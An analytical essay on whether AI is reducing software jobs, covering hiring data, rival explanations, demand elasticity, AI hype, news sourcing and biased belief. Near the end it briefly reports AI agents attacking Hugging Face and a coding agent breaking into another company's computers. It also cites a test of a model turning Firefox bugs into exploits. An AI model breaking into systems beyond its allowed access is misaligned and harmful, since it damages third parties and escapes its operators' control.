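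*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that AI is probably having little effect on total employment but may be partly responsible for the difficulties of new graduates. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed. The review says Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, but he said half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, where the evidence of harm is strongest.

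### What else happened in 2022

The sharpest fall in software postings came too early for AI to be the main cause. They dropped from 233.8 at the 2022 peak to 61.1 in May 2025, when coding agents were new and unreliable. They then rose 28 percent while METR's time horizon grew from under three hours to about a working week. If better AI were steadily reducing demand for developers, we would expect the largest falls after May 2025.

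Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative to AI as an explanation for the decline in software hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Software companies often spend for years before they earn much, and higher rates make distant profits worth less. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $100 today at interest rates near zero, but only $61 at 5 percent. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the first rate increase but before ChatGPT's release.

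Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are mostly not the ones most exposed to AI. Allowing for this sensitivity hardly changed their estimate for young workers. They concede that their measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it may miss what happened to software companies. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

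Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, when more shopping, work and meetings moved online. Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. Roughly 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, but this reversal doesn't explain the other 17.

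The third possible cause of the fall in software postings is a change in American tax law. Until 2022, a company could deduct the cost of developing software from its income in the year it spent the money. After that, it had to spread the deduction over five years and could claim only a tenth in the first year. Suppose a startup earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers. It would have had no taxable profit under the old rule, but under the new one it had a taxable profit of $900,000 and owed $189,000 at the 21 percent rate, although it had no money left. In July 2025, two months after software postings reached their low, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

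So the rebound could have a cause other than Claude Code, which Indeed suggests as a possible cause because the two began at about the same time. To test the tax explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed technology companies and computer occupations from their data and found almost the same decline among other young workers in exposed jobs. This is good evidence that the tax rule didn't cause the wider decline, but the test leaves out software developers, so it can't show how much the rule hurt them.

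*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same economists, concedes that other factors were at least partly responsible for the declines before 2024. The paper compares young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs within the same companies, which removes anything that affected a whole company equally, and finds that the decline became significant only in 2024. AI was much better by then and many more companies were using it, so it's plausible that AI has reduced the hiring of junior developers since. It probably did little to cause the crash of 2022 and 2023, which is the most dramatic part of most charts.

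### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Nobody counts how many people lose their jobs to AI. The figure newspapers quote comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and records the reasons employers give when they announce cuts. Employers cited AI for 121,401 job cuts from January to October 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. The German article *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) gives a total of 142,393 through November.

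These cuts come from all industries, so the number is not a count of lost programming jobs. They are also announcements, and some are plans for years ahead. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) notes, for example, that Procter & Gamble said in November it would reduce the workforce that makes and delivers its products by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. A company can change such a plan or carry it out by not replacing people who retire.

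The number of layoffs attributed to AI also varies too much from month to month to measure what AI can do. It was 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, and a few large announcements can produce swings like these. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI, "not just technology companies".

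Employers have a motive to blame layoffs on AI, because investors would rather hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that its sales are weak or that it hired too many people in 2021. Sam Altman, who would benefit from the belief that AI can replace workers, has accused companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. Other companies cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger said in April that even where AI wasn't replacing jobs, the money for them was going to AI. A developer laid off so that the company can buy computer chips has, in a sense, lost the job because of AI, but the layoff isn't evidence that AI can write the developer's code.

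Companies can also understate AI's role. A company may avoid mentioning AI because it fears bad publicity, and one that simply stops hiring graduates has no layoffs to announce. The count could overstate AI layoffs and still miss most of AI's effect on young developers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives a sensible test from Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast, which is whether a company's plan names the work that AI changes. An announcement that fails this test is weak evidence of AI's effect, even if the layoffs are real.

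Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts through November, 16 percent more than in the same months of 2025 and more than any other industry. But announced cuts across all industries fell 41 percent, to 692,510. This drop partly explains why the share attributed to AI has grown.

### When higher productivity cuts jobs

The elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. Multiplying the price by some factor multiplies the quantity people want by that factor raised to the power −e.

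Suppose AI lets each developer produce A times as much software and the price falls in step, to 1/A of what it was. Buyers then want A^e times as much software. Since each developer produces A times as much, the number of developers needed changes by a factor of

A^e / A = A^(e−1)

If AI lets each of a company's 100 developers produce 50 percent more, and the price of software falls by a third as a result, the number of developers the company needs depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 2, buyers want 2.25 times as much software, and the company needs 2.25/1.5 times as many developers, or 150. If it is 0.5, buyers want only 1.22 times as much, and the company needs 82. If it is 1, the number of developers doesn't change.

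The result depends on whether e is above or below 1, and a higher A only makes the gain or loss bigger. So even good measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers can't show whether programmers will lose their jobs.

The assumption that the price falls in step with rising productivity is generous, because software companies also pay for computers, offices and sales staff. If developers' pay is only half the cost of software and the other half stays the same, a 50 percent rise in productivity cuts the price by a sixth instead of a third. With e at 2, buyers then want 1.44 times as much software, and the company needs 1.44/1.5 times as many developers, or 96 for every 100 it had before, even though demand is quite elastic. The company would also need fewer developers if it kept the savings as profit or spent them on AI.

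Crane and Soto also point out that demand is more likely to be elastic in the long run, because companies need time to develop new products. Jobs could therefore fall first and recover later. An employer can cancel its graduate recruitment this month, but the business that would hire those graduates to build something new may not exist for another three years.

The formula also treats all developers as interchangeable. If experienced developers use AI to do work that they used to give to beginners, the total can rise while junior jobs disappear, which is roughly the pattern in the payroll data.

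### Decades of elastic demand, and the warning from textiles

Bessen, an economist at Boston University, argues that demand for software has been elastic for decades. From 2003 to 2025, the amount of software produced per American developer, adjusted for price changes, rose 150 percent, helped by better tools, automated testing, cloud computing and open-source code. Total output grew even faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, so companies needed more developers. Productivity growth has increased from 3.9 percent a year before ChatGPT to 6.0 percent since, although Bessen warns that three years of data are only suggestive. He finds it hard to see why a further 50 percent gain from AI would not also add jobs.

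At the historical average of 9.3 percent a year, software output takes about four and a half years to grow by 50 percent. If AI raised developers' productivity by 50 percent in two years, the number of developers would fall unless demand grew much faster than that average. Lower prices might make demand grow that fast, but past growth doesn't guarantee it.

The elasticity is also hard to work out from this history. If prices fell in step with productivity, at 3.9 percent a year, and output grew by 9.3 percent, e would seem to be about 2.3 (the logarithm of 1.093 divided by that of 1.039). But people also bought more software because they got smartphones and faster internet connections. If such changes would have increased demand by 5 percent a year even at constant prices, falling prices account for only about 4 percent a year, and e is close to 1. In that case productivity gains neither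 created nor destroyed many jobs, and the number of developers grew because of other inventions. Bessen's evidence shows that productivity and employment can rise together for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that one caused the other.

Bessen himself gives the best reason not to rely on the past. During the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth. Cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it, and textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothes and no longer bought much more when prices fell, so each improvement in the machines reduced the number of workers. Employment in the steel and car industries also grew for decades before falling.

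In the formula, e was above 1 for generations and then fell below it. A textile worker who expected machines to keep creating jobs because they always had would have been right for a whole career. That worker's grandchildren could have expected the same and lost their jobs.

Software may be further from that point than cloth was, because programs can be written for almost any purpose. Bessen thinks mass unemployment among developers is unlikely soon, since people still have to design new products and check that the software does what they intended. If AI took over that work as well, even very elastic demand wouldn't protect their jobs, because companies could produce the extra software without hiring anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make a much bolder claim than Bessen in their title, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. The employment figures support the part about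 what has happened so far, but they can't establish the prediction.

If demand for software were saturated, new programs would go unused. The MIT and Wharton finding that use of marketplace applications lagged behind their number is only weak evidence of this, because marketplaces don't include the large amount of software that companies write for themselves.

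## Why such claims spread and are believed

Sociologists who study technological expectations start from the observation that a bold forecast can be useful to the forecaster long before anybody knows whether it's true. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen explain in *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) that promises about a technology attract investors, give researchers and companies a common goal, and help politicians justify spending.

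A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. If a lab persuades investors that AGI is near, they fund the chips and researchers that make its models better. Similarly, an employer who believes that AI will soon do the work of junior developers may stop hiring them, and those jobs then disappear whether or not the AI can do the work. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling, because investors who expect no progress stop funding it.

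The theory explains why people make promises, but it doesn't predict which ones will come true. Musk missed his dates for AGI despite having plenty of money. The best-known popular version, the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", is also too simple. In it, each technology passes through a peak of excitement and a trough of disappointment before settling into ordinary use. But articles about AI in three big American newspapers peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023 after ChatGPT's release.

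Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI attracts an unusually durable kind of hype. Ordinary hype about a product ends when people can try it. "Deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time, which nobody can check and which can therefore keep attracting money. The vagueness also lets people invest in AGI even if they disagree about what it is, what it would be for and when it will arrive. A drug like insulin, by contrast, has a narrow purpose, and everybody can see if it fails.

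Altman's statement that OpenAI knows how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" fits this description well. Amodei's forecast about code and Lin's forecast for the end of 2027 don't, because people can check them. Belsunces Gonçalves analysed a selection of statements by AGI's promoters but didn't compare how much investors paid for vague and precise promises, so the paper can't show that vagueness raised the money. It also portrays the promoters as opponents of democratic regulation, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's request for legal speed limits.

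### Makers, users and outsiders

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, proposed that the people most confident in a technology are those who are committed to it but don't make it. Its makers are fairly uncertain because they know what can go wrong, and outsiders are the most uncertain. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the makers.

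In Anthropic's surveys, which are a rough test of the trough, confidence was lowest among people who had never used AI at work, higher among regular users, and highest among the company's staff. If the trough applied, regular users should have been more confident than the staff.

This counts against the trough, but not decisively. The theory is about how much people trust a technology, whereas the survey measured what they expected AI to be able to do in several years. Staff and the public largely agreed about what it can do now. Someone can also be very sure that AI will be powerful but very unsure that anyone can control it, as several safety researchers at the labs evidently are.

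The certainty trough, in which people who use a result are surer of it than those who produced it, better explains who overstated particular results. METR published long lists of warnings about its time horizon and its trial of programmers, but people who cited them left the warnings out. Carlini listed the faults of the C compiler whose development he had supervised. Sellke, who had searched for solutions to Erdős's problems, described the results accurately, but a vice president at his company didn't. There are exceptions. Boris Cherny leads the team that makes Claude Code, yet his figure of "pretty much 100%" for code written by AI was higher than his own company's. And the mistaken claim that 95 percent of company AI projects fail came from the original report, not from journalists.

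Myanna Lahsen found similar exceptions among scientists who build computer models of the climate. After observing and interviewing them, she concluded that they were sometimes worse than users at finding their models' flaws. She also found it difficult to distinguish makers from users. This is even harder at an AI lab, because the people who train a model may spend the whole day using it to write code.

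### Who speaks in the news

Most people hear about AI secondhand, and journalists have often relied on companies for the story. A 2018 study of British coverage by Oxford's Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reports that a third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Nearly 60 percent of articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, and journalists rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to a given problem.

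The pattern continued after ChatGPT's release. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, looked at New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The newspaper tended to present people from companies as experts on what AI could do, and academics and campaigners as skeptics. The study covers only one newspaper over three months, and some of the imbalance is reasonable, since an article about a company's new product should quote the company.

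Vicsek and colleagues have the best evidence on whether the choice of sources affects the story. They analysed 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, and recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the AI under discussion. They counted academics discussing a system they were developing as having a stake.

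| Who the article cites | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

A quarter of the articles cited no outside source. That's a crude measure of how often journalists check company claims, because a reporter can test a claim without quoting anybody, and in some of the 52 articles the journalists made the criticisms themselves. The table is also not proof that company sources make an article positive, since reporters naturally call the maker when they cover a successful product and the victims when they cover a scandal.

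The same articles contained more language of disappointment than of hype. Only five of the 208 mentioned a fear of massive job losses, and AGI hardly came up. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 that also found more critical reporting than people had assumed. Yet Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found coverage largely positive. The studies cover different years, countries and newspapers, and the Wall Street Journal was twice as likely as the Washington Post to stress benefits.

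In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two AI models to label 8,924 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and 4,000 comparison articles that mentioned AI or seemed to but were mainly about something else. About 33 percent of the North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But American and Canadian newspapers are negative in general, and slightly less so about AI, since about 41 percent of the North American comparison articles were negative.

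North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson from AI. Adjusting for their negative tone cut that gap to 5 points. The adjustment may go too far, because a warning about AI is usually what makes an article negative, so adjusting for tone also removes some of the caution that Piper and Pearman were trying to explain.

News coverage can be gloomy and still be led by industry. For example, a newspaper can base an alarming story entirely on a chief executive's prediction that AI will soon replace software engineers. This is roughly what happened to Amodei's remark at Davos, which headlines made darker and more confident.

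These studies provide little evidence about where many of the claims began. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, point out that six of the most comprehensive studies took most of their data from the New York Times, while most people get their news from free websites. Shumer's essay and the claim about Erdős's problems both started on X.

There is much less evidence about corrections. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that follow-up reporting was missing because journalists have often moved on to the next product by the time anyone can say whether the last one worked. This is an expert's impression, not a count, but her explanation is plausible because editors have an immediate reason to cover a launch or a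 new report and usually have no such reason to publish a correction months later. The claim about Erdős's problems was an exception because a mathematician refuted it almost at once, before most newspapers had written about it.

### Believing the welcome result

For the classic experiment on selective belief, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. The researchers varied which method supported which conclusion. Students on both sides thought the study they agreed with was better done. They also said reading both had made them surer of their original view, though later researchers have had more trouble reproducing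 this second result.

People probably judge studies of AI partly by whether they like the conclusions. Enthusiasts accepted a joke as a refutation of Apple's puzzle paper, and skeptics welcomed the 95 percent figure before they could read the report behind it. But these are anecdotes, and they don't establish that the readers' preferences caused their reactions. In an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, described by UC Irvine (2025), people generally overestimated how accurate a language model's answers were. That may help explain why users trust work that merely looks finished, but it doesn't explain why some people believe only good news about AI and others only bad.

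Being harder on unwelcome studies isn't always irrational. Suppose that studies of whether AI speeds up programmers get the right answer 70 percent of the time, and a new one finds that AI slows them down. A reader who was already 80 percent sure that AI helps should conclude that the study is probably wrong, with a chance of

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

A reader who thought there was only a 20 percent chance that AI helps should put the chance that the study is wrong at 10 percent. Both readers have reasoned correctly from their prior beliefs. They go wrong if they judge the study's method by its result, as the students did, or if the first reader dismisses ten such studies in a row as if each were the only one.

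The evidence on negative news is also about news in general, not AI claims in particular. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), by Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, used data from the website Upworthy, which had shown randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent. But *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), by Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman, studied sharing instead of clicks and found that New York Times readers were somewhat more likely to email positive articles than negative ones. They emailed articles that provoked awe, anger or anxiety more often, and sad ones less often.

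If the same holds for AI, claims that provoke wonder or alarm should spread more than dull qualifications. "AI will replace software engineers in 6 to 12 months" and "95 percent of AI projects fail" would both spread more than an estimate with a wide confidence interval. The episodes fit this pattern, but neither experiment tested it on AI.

People who write about AI for a living have another reason to take extreme positions. The security researcher Michał Zalewski, whom Luu quotes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, argues that a provocative position attracts more attention, which encourages the writer to become more provocative, until the position is a personal brand that the writer can't easily give up.

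### What the public expects

Many Americans believe AI will reduce the number of jobs without believing it will benefit the country. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in late 2024 about the next 20 years. Only 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 56 percent of the experts, while 64 percent of the public expected it to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of the experts. In another Pew poll, in June 2025, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 percent in 2021.

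Americans expect more job losses than experts do, although they expect less of AI by 2030 than Anthropic's staff do. These findings come from different polls with different questions, and the experts were not lab employees. Still, someone who has read both that AI will take everybody's job and that it doesn't work could easily end up with this combination of views. The combination may also be sensible, because an employer can replace a person with a machine that is worse but cheaper.

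More people are using AI despite worries about it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found in a six-country survey that the share of people using a chatbot or similar system every week rose from 18 to 34 percent in a year. Most were still occasional users, so many of their opinions about what AI can do must come partly from other people.

### Two charges of unfairness

Enthusiasts accuse skeptics of repeating weak studies because they like the conclusions. A commenter on a post by thezvi thought both sides quoted the headlines of weak studies "as gospel" whenever the result suited them.

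Ed Zitron, a writer whose newsletter attacks the AI industry, makes the opposite complaint in *How To Argue With An AI Booster*. He describes a "massive double standard" in which skeptics must constantly prove themselves and answer every small objection, while optimists can take a scenario like *AI 2027* seriously without anybody minding. He calls that scenario fan fiction and objects that the New York Times devoted a feature to it. He also repeats the claim that 95 percent of generative AI pilots are failing, and predicts that "boosters" will find a way to twist it.

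Barakat's finding that the New York Times cast outsiders as skeptics gives Zitron's complaint some support. But critics did examine the enthusiasts' most famous claims, including Amodei's forecast about code and Shumer's essay. Fortune printed both the essay and the 95 percent figure, so bold claims from both sides got into print easily, at least in that magazine.

Skeptics' claims can pass unexamined too. In *If You’re Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics*, the technology site Techdirt accused the New York Times of not explaining the reasons for public hostility to AI until the 38th paragraph of an article on the subject. A reader who disliked the Times article checked and found that earlier paragraphs mentioned copyright lawsuits, fears of a bubble and unwanted AI features in apps.

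Critics have now examined Zitron's own record. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", but Luu points out that its operating profit rose from $69 billion that year to $83 billion in 2025. In December 2024 Zitron said that generative AI products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year". In January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year earlier, though METR's time horizon had grown about sevenfold in between. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that a spreadsheet behind one of Zitron's estimates of Anthropic's revenue left out some dates and counted others twice.

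Luu, a programmer, has also found famous optimists to be wrong. Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say that 86 percent of a set of his predictions came true, but Luu counted 7 percent for the same set. In Luu's view, Kurzweil and Zitron both use numbers to look authoritative, and both can replace a failed prediction with a similar one for a later date. Their readers seem to forgive them equally, which is evidence against the idea that only optimists are forgiven for failed predictions, but it doesn't show how editors and journalists treat the two sides in general.

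To show a double standard, somebody would have to compare similar cases. One could collect dated claims from both sides that were equally bold, had equally good evidence and appeared in the same publications, and then count how many articles quoted an outside critic, how many claims anyone checked after the deadline, and how many were corrected. A simpler experiment would be to show editors a trial of programmers using AI, with the result reversed for half the editors. Zitron would be right about those editors if they demanded a larger sample when AI made people slower, and the enthusiasts would be right if they demanded a larger sample when AI made people faster.

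Some people have given up on comparing evidence. In *The Booster Shot*, Watters responded to Zitron's essay by saying that arguing with AI's promoters was like arguing with "addicts or cultists". Carrigan (2025), who generally admires her work, objected to the phrase in *The ugly pathologisation of ‘AI boosters’* and said such remarks were becoming more common. Kelsey Piper makes a fairer criticism, this time of the skeptics, in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*. She writes that Zitron doubts that AI has uses, that the uses have value, that the revenue is real and that the data centres will get built. He calls so many things impossible, she says, that nobody can tell which of his claims are plausible. A reader who rejects everything the companies say cannot notice when some of it comes true.

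### Are warnings a form of marketing?

Critics can also help sellers by believing their claims. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but calls the result frightening instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray". Meta tells investors that its advertising is very good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds is repeating its sales pitch.

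The article that said software engineers "may soon be an extinct species" was criti-hype in this sense. But the label fits only if the company's claim is false, which requires separate evidence. Someone who warned in early 2025 that AI would soon write most of Google's code was repeating an industry claim that proved right. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports that Vinsel has since complained that critical researchers prefer to study hyped technologies that few people use and that do no harm yet. That complaint no longer fits generative AI well, since a third of people use it every week.

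Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* presents talk of AI catastrophe as something people say "when they're selling something". Techdirt adds that such talk, often from wealthy insiders, exaggerates what language models can do and distracts from the harm they do now.

If companies issue these warnings mainly to sell their products, the warnings should make the products look powerful, and many do. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos but didn't release it to the public, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In one test, Mythos turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for its predecessor. The test used a copy of Firefox without some of its defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers had already fixed. Without those two bugs, Mythos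 fully succeeded 4.4 percent of the time. Rob Wiblin, who had been careful with the 95 percent figure, repeated the 72 percent figure. But Anthropic also published the lower figure, which a company interested only in frightening people into buying would have withheld.

If companies issue warnings to attract investors, they should do so when they need money. Amodei published his call for a slowdown in September, shortly before Anthropic sold its shares, which fits this explanation. The timing fits sincere concern equally well, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and Amodei gave that as his reason.

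Marketing explains other facts badly. Jensen Huang opposed the slowdown, though his company has earned enormous sums from the boom and most sellers would presumably advertise danger if it sold AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon resigned before his Anthropic shares vested, though people with nothing to sell should be less worried if the warnings are marketing. Companies should also prefer glamorous dangers to embarrassing ones, such as a coding agent breaking into another company's computers, which is unlikely to please a business choosing a similar agent.

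A warning that puts off a customer, such as a cautious bank, could still impress an investor who wants to own part of the most powerful technology in the world. A test could show both groups the same description of a model, with and without the warning, and ask what they would pay. Without such a test, the argument that warnings are marketing is too flexible, because it explains reassurances equally well and so gives no reason to disbelieve either. For example, Google DeepMind's report that AI was not speeding up its research reassured people about the danger, and a cynic could call that marketing too.
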